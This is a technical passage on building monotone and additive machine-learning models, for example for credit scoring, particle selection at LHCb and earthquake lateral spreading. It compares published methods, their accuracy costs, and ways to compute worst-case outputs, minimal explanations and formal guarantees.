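The drawback of a lattice is its size, because the number of corners doubles with every feature. Ten features need 1,024 corner values, and twenty need more than a million. Developers therefore add up many small lattices that each use a few features, or stack them in layers as a deep lattice network. Both remain monotone as long as the combining weights are not negative. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2023) describes deep lattice networks as the most widely used method in practice, but criticizes them for having a rigid structure and needing very many parameters.

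### Neural networks with sign constraints

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function called the activation. If no weight is negative and the activation never decreases as its input increases, raising an input to the network can't lower any unit's output, including the final one. For a feature that should lower the score, such as years in job, the developer reverses the sign of its weights in the first layer. A feature with no required direction can have first-layer weights of either sign, or it can go through a separate, unrestricted network whose outputs feed into the constrained one.

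This method is about thirty years old, but with the most popular activation, ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), the network is monotone but can only represent curves that rise at a constant or increasing rate. ReLU is convex, since its slope is 0 below zero and 1 above it. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying ReLU to a convex function gives another convex function, so the whole network is convex.

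Suppose the true contributions of zero, one and two late payments are 0, 1.0 and 1.5, so that the second payment matters less than the first. A convex curve's value at one payment can't exceed the average of its values at zero and two, which is 0.75 here. Even if the error is spread evenly over the three points, the network must be off by at least 0.125 somewhere, however many neurons it has. Runje and Shankaranarayana demonstrate the problem with the function x³ between −1 and 1, which always rises but is concave below zero. Going from 2 to 32 neurons barely improved the fit.

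Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, also found that non-negative weights severely limit ReLU networks. They showed that monotone networks can need far more neurons than unrestricted ones to approximate a monotone function.

Older monotone networks avoided convexity by using activations with an upper and a lower limit, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. These networks are hard to train because the activation is almost flat over most of its range, which leaves the training algorithm with little information about how to adjust the weights. Their output also has an upper limit, so if risk keeps rising beyond the training data, their predictions must eventually level off. This satisfies the monotonicity rule but may predict the risk poorly.

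Runje and Shankaranarayana fix this by adding a reflected version of the activation. If the original is ρ(z), the reflected version is −ρ(−z). For ReLU this is min(0, z), which is concave because it rises until z reaches zero and then stays flat. They divide the units in a layer into three groups, which use the original activation, the reflected one, and a bounded one made by joining parts of both. For ReLU, the bounded version limits z to values between −1 and 1. None of the three ever decreases as z increases, so the proof of monotonicity still holds.

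They prove that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function of k features on a bounded, closed domain with at most k hidden layers. The proof uses only the bounded activation, but in their experiments networks with mostly unbounded activations were easier to train and more accurate. A developer can also make the monotone output convex by using only the convex activation in every layer, or concave by using only the reflected activation.

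Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) show in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that the separate bounded activation is unnecessary. They prove that four layers suffice, however many features there are, if the activations alternate between ones that flatten on the left and ones that flatten on the right. Applying ReLU after a reflected ReLU gives a ramp that is flat at both ends, and large weights make the ramp close to a step. Adding up steps of different heights can reproduce any monotone pattern in the data.

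A layer with no positive weights reverses the direction of change, so a network with an even number of such layers is monotone. Reversing the signs of the weights in two neighbouring layers has the same effect as reflecting the activation between them. Their proof therefore implies that an ordinary ReLU network with four layers of non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function, whereas one with non-negative weights can represent only convex ones.

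In the version that Sartor and colleagues recommend, weights can have either sign. A positive weight w contributes w·ρ(x), and a negative one contributes w·ρ(−x). With ReLU as ρ, a weight of 2 gives 2·max(0, x), which is flat and then rises. A weight of −2 gives −2·max(0, −x), which rises and then becomes flat. The contribution never falls in either case, so ordinary training software can adjust the weights without any constraint on their values.

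### Adding a linear term to a network with a bounded slope

The construction in Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, needs no sign constraints. They start with a network g whose slope in every feature lies between −λ and λ, for some λ that the developer chooses. Then they add λx for each feature x in which the model should be monotone:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the monotone features)

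The slope of f in each of these features lies between 0 and 2λ at every input, inside or outside the range of the data, so f never decreases when any of these features increases.

The method limits the slope of g by scaling down the weights in each layer so that the layers together can't multiply a change in one input by more than λ. It also replaces ReLU with an activation that sorts the values it receives in small groups, because ReLU loses too much slope under these limits. With λ = 1, for example, a ReLU network limited this way can't represent |x|. The lost slope matters because g has to fall at the full rate of λ wherever the final score should stay level.

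The limit on the slope also guarantees that raising a monotone feature by one unit won't raise the score by more than 2λ, so a small measurement error has a limited effect. But it prevents the model from representing a jump or any steeper rise. If the true risk climbs faster than 2λ per unit, the model will be wrong there until the developer chooses a larger λ.

Nolte and colleagues trained this model and an unconstrained network on noisy one-dimensional data, using ten random seeds for each. Outside the range of the data, the unconstrained networks produced unpredictable curves, some of which followed the noise downward, while the monotone networks' curves never fell.

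They developed the method for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where protons collide 40 million times a second. The sensors produce too much data to store, so software has to decide immediately which collisions to keep. One task is to recognize particles containing a beauty or charm quark, which travel about a centimetre before they decay. Candidates that travelled further and have more momentum across the beam are more likely to be real, but the simulated training data also include background events with extreme values. An unconstrained network learned to reject candidates that had travelled very far, so it missed the longest-lived particles.

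When its score was required to rise with both features, the network kept a nearly constant share of real particles at all lifetimes above a few picoseconds, but it detected a few per cent fewer particles overall. The physicists wanted this trade-off because an unknown particle could appear as an outlier that no simulation includes. Boosted trees using Auguste and colleagues' method were also monotone, but their jagged boundary between accepted and rejected events can cause problems in later analysis. Nolte and colleagues report that LHCb was using their network in 2022 to select data in real time, at about 40 terabits per second. The network can still select background events by mistake, because those with extreme values also get high scores.

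### Penalties, proofs and corrections

A developer can keep an ordinary network and add a penalty to its training loss. At each training step, the software samples some inputs, measures the slope in each feature that should be monotone, and penalizes any negative slope.

Violations between the sampled points are easy to miss. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network with a monotonicity penalty to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, which cover 6,172 people arrested in Florida. Its score was supposed to rise with each of four counts of past offences. They plotted the score against each count separately for one person's record, and all four curves were monotone. But the score rose when several counts fell at once. The plots didn't show this because they covered only four lines in a four-dimensional space.

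**Proof after training.** Liu and colleagues train the network with the penalty, then try to prove that it is monotone. They compute its lowest slope anywhere in the input domain and accept the network if this is zero or more. Otherwise they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. With the plain penalty, the lowest slope always came out slightly below zero, so they had to modify the penalty.

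The following small network, invented for illustration, shows how the proof works:

score = 0.5·max(0, x − 1) − 0.4·max(0, x − 3)

The network has two neurons, one that switches on above one late payment and another that switches on above three. The slope is 0 up to one late payment, 0.5 between one and three, and 0.1 above three, so the score never falls despite the second neuron's negative weight. The slope would be −0.4 only if the second neuron were on while the first was off, which never happens.

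Liu and colleagues represent each neuron by a variable that is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. Linear inequalities link these variables to the inputs and rule out combinations that no input produces. Finding the lowest slope is then a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimization problem for which commercial solvers exist. If the lowest slope is negative, the solver can return an input where monotonicity fails.

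This approach accepts networks that a simple check of the signs of the weights would reject. In one trained network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotone feature to the output had a negative product of weights, but the network was still monotone.

With 100 neurons, the proof took less than four seconds on a machine with 48 processor cores. Exact solutions become impractical at around a thousand on-off variables, although the solver can stop early once it has ruled out a negative slope. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues prove that each successive pair of layers is monotone, which implies that the whole network is too. A network can be monotone even if some pairs aren't, so they penalize violations in every pair during training. The proof covers only the chosen range of each feature, and it doesn't slow the network's predictions.

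*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) leaves the trained network unchanged and corrects its outputs at prediction time. Suppose a network predicts default risks of 20%, 35%, 30% and 40% for an applicant with zero, one, two and three late payments. The upper correction replaces each prediction with the highest prediction for that number of late payments or fewer, which gives 20%, 35%, 35% and 40%. The lower correction uses the lowest prediction for that number or more, which gives 20%, 30%, 30% and 40%.

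The upper correction is monotone for any network, because a higher number of late payments only adds candidates to the search for the highest prediction. With several monotone features, the search has to cover all of them jointly, because taking the highest prediction along each feature separately can leave violations of monotonicity.

The lender still has to choose between the two corrections, and an applicant with one or two late payments would prefer the lower one. Sivaraman and colleagues pick whichever fits the training data better. The correction also depends on the input domain, because widening a feature's range adds candidates and can change existing predictions.

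Each prediction requires one query to a solver, which added a few seconds on a small dataset of car fuel economy. Looking for the worst violation anywhere in the domain took 48 minutes for a single feature, because the solver must search for a pair of inputs instead of starting from a given one. The time per prediction grows with the size of the network. A lender deciding one application at a time could accept a few seconds, but at three seconds each, 100,000 applications would take about three and a half days on one machine. The method is far too slow for selecting particle collisions.

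Sivaraman and colleagues also use violations during training. For each training example, they find the worst violations involving it, add those inputs to the training data with adjusted labels, and train again. Retraining reduced the number of test examples with a violation by 62% on average but did not always eliminate them, so only the correction guarantees that the model follows the rule. Retraining also seems to improve accuracy. On the Boston housing data, retraining with a rule about crime rates reduced the squared error from 14.37 to 11.66, although both figures have margins of more than 2. The correction alone changed accuracy very little.

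### What monotonicity costs in accuracy

Developers of monotone networks have tested their methods on several of the same datasets. The table gives their published accuracy or error for COMPAS, for loan defaults (five of 28 features monotone) and for the fuel economy of 398 cars (three of seven features monotone).

| Method | COMPAS accuracy | Loan default accuracy | Fuel economy, squared error |
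|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with constraints | 68.5% | 63.7% | – |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 13.34 |
| Penalty followed by proof | 68.8% | 65.2% | – |
| Retraining on violations, with correction | – | – | 8.81 |
| Reflected activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 8.37 |
| Bounded slope plus linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | 7.58 |
| Weights of either sign | 69.5% | 65.4% | 7.34 |

These differences are too small to choose a method by, except perhaps for the lattice network's large error on cars. The COMPAS test set has 1,235 people, so a percentage point is about 12 of them. A plain network with non-negative weights scored 67.3% on COMPAS in Liu and colleagues' comparison and 69.3% in Sartor and colleagues', who used sigmoid activations. Setting up the baseline carefully apparently matters more than choosing among the newer methods. Runje and Shankaranarayana also averaged only the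 best five of ten runs, which makes their results look better. The methods differ more in size: on the loan data, their network had 177 parameters and the lattice network had 29,949.

None of these comparisons includes the same model without constraints, so they don't measure how much the constraints reduce predictive performance. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) makes that comparison for boosted trees that predict credit default or bankruptcy. For each of the 15 combinations of five public datasets and three boosting libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without, using the same training and test records, features and search over settings. Koklev chose the direction of each constraint from economic reasoning and earlier research, checked it against the training data, and left features with an unclear direction unconstrained.

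The main measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so it also reflects whether the probabilities are right. The ranges show the relative change across the three libraries, and negative numbers mean the constraints helped.

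| Dataset | Training records | Constrained features | Loss in AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |
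| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced predictive performance. The Lending Club result is especially relevant to unseen inputs, because Koklev trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018. He split the other four datasets randomly.

Wang and Gupta's six constraints reduced accuracy on the Taiwan records by about one percentage point, a drop they attributed to chance. Koklev found that constrained models performed worse on the same records with all three libraries, and the margins of error exclude zero each time. Koklev used different constraints and a different measure, but the drop Wang and Gupta found now looks more likely to be real.

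The Polish data stand out because the loss in AUC is modest, but the Brier score is about 13% worse and a measure that concentrates on the rare bankrupt companies is 14% to 16% lower. A bank that looked only at AUC would miss most of the loss in performance. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints may be too many for a dataset of this size. The German data are consistent with this, since they are even smaller but have only four constraints and show no clear loss. However, this explanation rests on a single dataset with many constraints and few records. In addition, the margins of error come from resampling the test records, so they don't include the variation from training on a different sample. Earthquake models, covered in a later section, lost more accuracy than this.

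Koklev also reversed the direction of every constraint and retrained the XGBoost models. The retrained models were just as monotone as the correctly constrained ones, but the average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on Give Me Some Credit it reached 21.2%.

On the Polish data, reversing the constraints increased the loss by a factor of only 1.6. Koklev concludes that constraints in either direction hurt performance on these data, but also recommends reconsidering any constraints that hurt it about as much as reversed ones. That recommendation applies to the 41 Polish constraints. Many of the features are financial ratios, which may share components such as total assets or sales. A monotonicity constraint describes the effect of changing one feature while all the others stay fixed, and a ratio that signals health on its own may not do so under that condition.

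## Computing the most extreme outputs of monotone and additive models

A monotonicity rule fixes the direction in which a score can move, but not how far. A lender may also want to know the highest probability of default its model can give anyone, or whether every applicant with six late payments gets a probability of at least 20%. Answering such a question can require searching the whole input domain if the model is unrestricted, but it takes much less work if the model is monotone or additive, sometimes just one evaluation.

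### One corner bounds a whole box

Suppose the input domain is a box, meaning that each feature can take any value in its range regardless of the other features. In the loan model, the applicant with the highest debt ratio, the most late payments and a brand-new job then has the highest score in the box. Changing any other applicant's features to these values one at a time never lowers the score, so no other applicant can score higher. Setting every feature to its opposite extreme gives the lowest score.

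Two evaluations therefore give the exact range of outputs for the box, however many features there are. A box with 20 features has about a million corners, but the directions of the monotonicity rules identify the two where the output is lowest and highest. The argument doesn't depend on the model's internal structure, so it works for boosted trees or a large monotone neural network as well as for three curves on paper.

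This method also works for part of the domain. If the domain ends at six late payments, the 20% rule applies only to applicants with exactly six, and the model's lowest prediction among them is for the applicant with the lowest debt ratio and the longest job history. The loan model gives this applicant only 11.9%, so a single evaluation shows that it breaks the rule. A result of 20% or more would have proved that the model follows the rule for everyone with six late payments.

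Many models are monotone in only some of their features. A developer can set the monotone features to their worst values and search over the rest. If five of a model's 28 features are monotone, 23 are still left to search, so a few monotonicity rules may not make the search manageable.

### How many inputs one tested case covers

If a monotone model gives someone a 15% probability of default, it gives at most 15% to everyone with no more debt, no more late payments and at least as many years in the job. This helps when each check takes a lot of work, for example because a credit officer reviews predictions by hand. An officer who has seen the model approve one applicant knows it will also approve everyone who is at least as good on all three features.

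Most pairs of applicants are not comparable in this way, because each is better on something. Pick two applicants, Ana and Ben, at random, and suppose that the features are continuous and independent of each other. On any single feature, Ana is the worse risk with probability 1/2, so she is worse on all d features with probability (1/2)^d. Ben is worse on all of them with the same probability. They are comparable if either happens, which has probability

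2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d).

This is 25% for three features, about 0.2% for ten and one in 524,288 for twenty.

Randomly chosen test cases therefore provide little information about a new applicant's score. To put an upper limit on that score, the lender needs a tested case that is at least as risky on every feature. With ten features, one tested case in 1,024 qualifies on average. The share is lower for most applicants, because a few very safe applicants with many qualifying cases raise the average. For half of all new applicants, fewer than one case in about 16,000 qualifies.

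Real features are rarely independent. More pairs of applicants are comparable if people with high debts also tend to have late payments and short job histories, or if applicants have tied values. More pairs conflict if a bad value on one feature tends to come with a good value on another. A lender can also choose its own test cases. Testing a case with the group's worst value on every feature bounds the model's output for the whole group, even if no real applicant has that combination.

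### Adding up the highest points of separate curves

The corner argument applies only when the output is monotone in every feature, so it can't handle a U-shaped curve such as the one for body temperature in the pneumonia model. If the model is additive, we can instead maximize each curve separately. Let M1, M2, …, Md be the highest values that the curves f1, f2, …, fd reach within their features' ranges. No curve can contribute more than its maximum, so no input can score more than the constant plus M1 + M2 + … + Md. If the features can vary independently, some input in the box maximizes every curve at once, and its score equals this sum. Adding the curves' lowest values to the constant gives the minimum score in the same way.

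For the loan model, the calculation is:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2 | −2 |
| Debt-to-income | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Late payments | 0 | 2.0 |
| Years in job | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Score | −4 | 2 |
| Probability of default | 1.8% | 88.1% |

Converting scores to probabilities preserves their order, so the lowest and highest scores give the lowest and highest probabilities. No applicant in the domain, seen or unseen, can get a probability outside this range.

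Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that the amount of computation this takes grows only linearly with the number of features. A straight line needs to be checked only at the two ends of its range, and a step function only once per step. The table also shows how much each feature contributes to an extreme score, which a single evaluation at a corner does not.

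### What one interaction does to the calculation

Now suppose the developer adds an interaction term worth 0.8 for applicants with both a high debt ratio and no late payments, and 0 for everyone else. Adding its maximum to the other terms' maximums gives 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8, or 94%.

No applicant can get this score, because late payments contribute 2.0 only at their maximum number, while the interaction contributes 0.8 only when there are none. The highest score with no late payments is −2 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.8, or 69%, so the true maximum is still 2.0. The 2.8 figure is still a valid upper limit, but it is higher than necessary. A lender relying on it to check a rule that no prediction may exceed 90% would wrongly conclude that the model might break the rule.

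To get the exact maximum, the developer can search debt and late payments jointly. If each has ten values, that means checking 100 combinations instead of 20 separate values. When interactions overlap, the joint search has to include more features. If late payments also interact with income, and income has ten values too, the search covers 1,000 combinations. More efficient methods can exploit the pattern of overlaps, but no known method is fast for every pattern. For example, suppose all the features are yes-or-no, and each pairwise term adds 1 when exactly one of its two features is present. Finding the highest score is then the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

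This matters because many additive models include interactions. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), whose curves are step functions learned by boosting, usually has some pairwise terms.

A model with an interaction still has an easily computed maximum if the whole model is monotone. Suppose the first late payment adds 0.8 to the score, as in the spline example. For an applicant with high debt, losing the interaction exactly cancels that increase. The score still never falls as late payments or debt increase, so evaluating the worst corner gives the exact maximum of 2.0. A developer who wants both interactions and easy worst cases therefore has a reason to keep the full score monotone, not just the individual curves.

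### Finding the largest disagreement with a trusted model

A high score can be correct. An applicant with the maximum debt, the most late payments and a new job may well have an 88% chance of default. Wei and colleagues therefore compare the model with a reference model that people already consider safe, and look for the input on which the two differ most. They call this difference the maximum deviation.

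The reference could be an established credit score, a simple model that experts have checked, or the version of a system that has been running without trouble. If the reference is a constant, such as the average prediction, the problem reduces to finding the model's most extreme outputs. The search covers a certification set, which should contain every input the model could conceivably receive. Wei and colleagues include both improbable inputs, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, and groups of people missing from the training data.

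How hard the search is depends on the form of both models:

- A decision tree gives the same output throughout each leaf. For two trees, it is enough to compare the pairs of leaves that overlap, at most 80 pairs if one tree has eight leaves and the other ten.
- Each leaf of a reference tree is a box with a constant prediction. For an additive model, the sum-of-maxima calculation gives the highest and lowest output in each leaf, so a reference tree with eight leaves requires 16 calculations.
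- The difference between two additive scores is itself additive, so the largest gap between them comes from the same calculation. This gives the gap in log-odds, and the largest gap in probability may be at another input.

The largest deviation is harder to compute for tree ensembles such as random forests, because every input falls into one leaf of each tree and the number of possible combinations of leaves can be enormous. Wei and colleagues' search tracks the largest deviation found so far and an upper limit on what the unexplored combinations could produce. The true maximum lies between the two, so the search gives a usable answer even if it stops early. They allowed two hours per run. On census data about income, the upper limit fell as they added trees to a random forest, possibly because averaging more trees makes the output smoother. Wei and colleagues offer no tailored method for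 neural networks.

They also found that testing only on real records missed some of the largest deviations. When they extended the search from the test records to a small box around each one, the maximum deviation increased for both logistic regression and additive models, on both the income and mortgage data.

On the income data, the reference was a tree with eight leaves and 85.0% accuracy, and the new model was an EBM without interactions, with 86.2%. As the boxes grew, the largest deviations settled at inputs with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, where the EBM's curve for capital losses has an odd dip. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the dip is probably an artefact. Such a narrow range barely affects accuracy, but the search found the dip without anyone having to inspect the curves.

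Wei and colleagues' mortgage example used US applications from 2018, about 93% of which were approved. They imagined a lender that trusts a tree with eight leaves and is considering an EBM that ranks applicants better, with an AUC of about 0.8 against 0.75. The EBM's predicted chance of approval exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants who had a debt-to-income ratio above 52% and had requested preapproval. The tree gave these applicants a low chance of approval, but the EBM put a large weight on the preapproval request. An expert might well prefer the tree's prediction.

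In the opposite disagreement, the EBM looks more plausible and the tree too crude. One leaf of the tree gave everyone in it a 65.2% chance of approval, but the EBM predicted a much lower chance for some of them, such as applicants with a debt ratio of 52%, an income of at most $28,500 and a loan for the full value of a $120,000 property. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate and not as a score to minimize.

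In a third dataset, of Lending Club loans, the additive models deviated much less from the reference than logistic regression did. Each feature's contribution in logistic regression is a straight line, so it keeps growing toward the end of the range, while the additive models' curves level off. The most extreme input for logistic regression had an annual income of $100 and a debt-to-income ratio of 999%. A developer who expects outliers can therefore limit how extreme the outputs get by capping the curves, although a capped curve will understate the risk if the risk keeps rising past the cap.

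### Combinations that cannot occur

A box includes every combination of values, even impossible ones. The extreme inputs for the income data included a female husband, which Wei and colleagues consider impossible, although those features contributed little to the deviation. In the Lending Club data, formulas link debt ratios, income and monthly instalments, and it is unclear whether the extreme inputs satisfy them.

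Suppose the loan model has an additional curve for the length of the credit history, worth 0.7 below three months and 0 from then on. The sum of maxima rises to 2.7, or 93.7%. But that score belongs to someone with six late payments in under three months. If each applicant has one loan with monthly payments, a history that short can contain at most two. Splitting the domain into two boxes gives the correct answer:

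- With less than three months of history, there are at most two late payments, which contribute 1.15 on the spline's straight line between one and three. The highest score is −2 + 1.5 + 1.15 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.85.
- With three months or more, the highest score is 2.0, as before.

The true maximum is therefore 2.0. More generally, including impossible inputs can only make the calculated range too wide. A range that is too wide can cause a false alarm, but a limit proved for the whole box also holds for the possible inputs inside it. The same is true of the corner argument, where the worst corner may describe an applicant who can't exist.

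Removing unlikely combinations as well would defeat the purpose. Wei and colleagues ignore how likely an input is because harmful outputs often come from inputs that nobody anticipated, and they accept that the resulting limits may be more cautious than necessary.

### Features that settle a prediction

The same arithmetic can explain an individual decision. A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, no matter how the other features vary within stated ranges. The full set of features always meets this definition, so an explanation is useful only if it contains few features.

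Suppose the lender declines anyone with a score of 0 or more. An applicant's debt contributes 1.1, three late payments contribute 1.5 and a short job history contributes 0.4, so the score is −2 + 1.1 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.0. Within the changes the lender wants to consider, debt could lower the score by at most 0.9, late payments by at most 0.35 and job history by at most 0.5.

If the debt ratio stays fixed, the other two features can lower the score by at most 0.85, which is not enough to reverse the decision. The debt ratio alone is therefore a sufficient explanation. Late payments and job history together are another, because the debt ratio alone can't lower the score by more than 0.9. Neither can be dropped from this pair. A common method starts with all the features fixed and releases each in turn if the prediction remains guaranteed without it. If it releases the debt ratio first, it ends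 with the pair and misses the single-feature explanation.

Releasing the features with the smallest possible losses first finds the smallest explanation in an additive model. Because the losses add up, releasing any other two features would lose at least as much as releasing the two with the smallest losses. In this example, those two are late payments and job history, which leaves debt as the explanation.

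*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to neural additive models (NAMs), in which each curve is a small neural network. The lowest point of such a curve is hard to find, so the method uses a verifier, a program that proves statements about neural networks, to check whether the curve ever falls below a given value. Each check halves the interval that contains the lowest point. The checks continue until the intervals for different features' losses no longer overlap, at which point the order of the losses is certain. The checks for different features can run in parallel.

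A second search finds how many features the explanation needs. For 30 features, this takes about five checks of the full model, whereas trying every subset could take a billion. If two features have almost equal losses, ordering them takes more checks, but the total number of checks is still at most proportional to the size of the model's description.

Bassan and colleagues compared their method with the one-at-a-time method, which took features either in a fixed order or in order of how sensitive the prediction is to each. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time.

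| Dataset | Smallest explanation | One at a time, fixed order | One at a time, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The method guarantees the smaller size, but it doesn't always save time. It was much faster on two datasets and slower than both alternatives on the home equity loans.

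### Why sampled curves can mislead

People usually read a NAM by plotting each curve from a set of sampled points. Bassan and colleagues tested whether such sampling is good enough by replacing every call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The resulting explanations looked better, averaging 2.7 features on the credit data and 3.0 on the home equity loans, and took five to seven seconds. But the verifier could confirm only 31% of the credit explanations and 25% of the home equity ones.

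Sampling a curve can miss a narrow dip between two points, so a feature that could reverse the decision may look harmless. The errors also add up over all the released features, and little margin may remain once the method has released as many as it can. A plot accurate enough to show a curve's general shape can therefore be too inaccurate for a proof.

The problem arises because the shape of the neural curves is unconstrained, not because the model is additive. An EBM's step function has a finite list of values, so a program can find the exact minimum by checking them. A monotone curve has its minimum at one end of the range. Developers who replace neural curves with step functions or monotone curves no longer need a verifier for this task.

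Bassan and colleagues note that monotone models without additivity have the opposite difficulty. Checking an explanation is easy because it takes one evaluation, with every released feature set to the value that most favours the other decision. Finding the smallest explanation remains hard because the losses from individual features can no longer be summed.

### Interactions and the search for small explanations

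Interactions stop the losses from adding up in a NAM too. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies NAMs with terms that depend on several features together. The order of such a model is the largest number of features in any term. The paper's main theorem is that, at some fixed order, finding the smallest sufficient explanation is as hard as for unrestricted neural networks.

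Finding a small set of features whose values guarantee the prediction is harder than an NP-complete problem because it involves both searching over sets and checking that the prediction holds for every setting of the other features. Under standard assumptions, the number of calls to a verifier must grow faster than any polynomial in the worst case.

The theorem is true, but the paper's proof has a gap. The proof encodes a logic formula in the model, with one interaction term for each group of conditions that makes the formula true. As written, it requires every group to have at most a fixed number of conditions and one group to mention every feature. Together, these requirements would limit the number of features and make the problem easy.

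A different encoding avoids this. Each choice in the formula gets two yes-or-no features, one per answer, and both are present in the input to be explained. The score drops sharply if both features of any pair are absent. An explanation limited to as many features as there are pairs must therefore fix exactly one feature in each pair, which amounts to choosing an answer. The features for the formula's other variables remain free. This encoding needs only terms with at most three features. Neither encoding settles the question for models with only pairwise terms.

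Refaeli and colleagues also give two ways to make the problem manageable. One is to require a strongly sufficient explanation, which guarantees the prediction even if a released feature can take different values in different terms. The figure of 2.8 in the loan example assumed this, since one term used the most late payments and another used none. This assumption lets the algorithm calculate each term's worst loss separately. Every strongly sufficient explanation is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may contain more features than necessary.

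The other way is to keep the interactions sparse. The algorithm groups features that share a term, directly or through other features. If every group is small, it can treat each group as a single unit and find the smallest ordinary explanation exactly. In both cases, the verifier supplies upper and lower limits on each possible loss, and an optimization program finds the smallest explanation under each set of limits. If the two answers have the same size, that size is correct. Otherwise, the algorithm tightens the limits and tries again.

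The researchers tested both approaches on nine tabular datasets with pairwise terms, letting features vary only within a small distance of each input. With sparse interactions, their method found the smallest explanations on all nine datasets and was fastest on seven. On the German credit data, its explanations used 31% of the features on average and took 216 seconds, compared with 66% and 3,064 seconds for one of the one-at-a-time methods and 55% and 1,620 seconds for the other.

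The stronger requirement gave a less clear advantage. In models with every possible pairwise term, the method was fastest on eight datasets but had the smallest explanations on only four. On the diabetes data, where an exhaustive search was possible, strongly sufficient explanations averaged 0.82 features and the smallest ordinary ones averaged 0.62. Averages can fall below one because some predictions could not change within the permitted distance.

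For three of the datasets, the table shows what interactions gained in accuracy and what they cost in time per explanation.

| Dataset | No interactions | Sparse pairwise terms | All pairwise terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 86.2%, 6 s | 87.8%, 50 s | 88.9%, 72 s |
| COMPAS | 66.5%, 4 s | 68.0%, 40 s | 67.4%, 26 s |
| Heart disease | 85.2%, 1 s | 85.2%, 183 s | 85.2%, 131 s |

On the heart disease data, interactions made explanations more than a hundred times slower to compute without improving accuracy, though the test set had only 61 patients. The accuracy gain on California housing is more convincing because that test set had 4,128 records.

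Larger interactions quickly became impractical. On bicycle rental data, going from pairwise terms to terms with up to three features raised accuracy from 91.6% to 91.8% and the average time from about four minutes to 15 minutes. With terms of up to four features, accuracy reached 93.0%, but the method produced a usable explanation within an hour for only 32% of the inputs.

Refaeli and colleagues chose the sparse groups themselves in these tests, so they also checked whether small groups arise naturally. They trained ordinary neural networks on the diabetes and heart disease data, detected the most important interactions and built additive models from those alone. The largest groups had only three or four features. The additive models made four more errors than the original network among 154 diabetes patients and two more among 61 heart patients. These results are encouraging, but both datasets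 are small, with eight and 13 features.

Most of these explanations hold only near the input. When Refaeli and colleagues let each continuous feature of the heart disease data vary over its entire range in the training data, strongly sufficient explanations grew from 29% of the features to 61%, and the average computation time rose from 131 to 303 seconds. A lender that tells an applicant which features determined a decision should therefore also state the range within which the other features could have varied without changing it.

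## Checking the requirements that the form leaves open

Monotonicity rules can't express some requirements, such as an upper limit on the output or a rule that applies only when several conditions hold at once. To check these, a developer can use formal verification, which either proves that a trained model obeys a requirement throughout the input domain or finds a counterexample, an input that breaks it.

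*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) does this for models of earthquake damage. Lateral spreading happens when shaking liquefies wet soil and the ground shifts permanently sideways, usually toward a river bank or another free face. The data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. The ground moved more than 0.3 m, which counts as spreading, at 42% of them. The models use four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, slope, and peak ground acceleration, which measures shaking in multiples of gravity (g). They predict spreading when the log-odds score f is above 0, which means a probability above 50%.

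### Four rules for an earthquake model

In the table, w is groundwater depth in metres, d is distance in kilometres, s is slope in per cent and a is shaking in g. The arrow means "implies".

| Rule | In words | In logic, for every site in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater | Never predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m | w > 5 ⇒ f(w, d, s, a) ≤ 0 |
| Shaking | Stronger shaking never lowers the score | a₁ ≤ a₂ ⇒ f(w, d, s, a₁) ≤ f(w, d, s, a₂) |
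| Distance | Never predict spreading far from a free face under weak shaking | d > 2.5 and a < 0.35 ⇒ f(w, d, s, a) ≤ 0 |
| Flat ground | The same, but only where the ground is also nearly flat | s < 0.1 and d > 2.5 and a < 0.35 ⇒ f(w, d, s, a) ≤ 0 |

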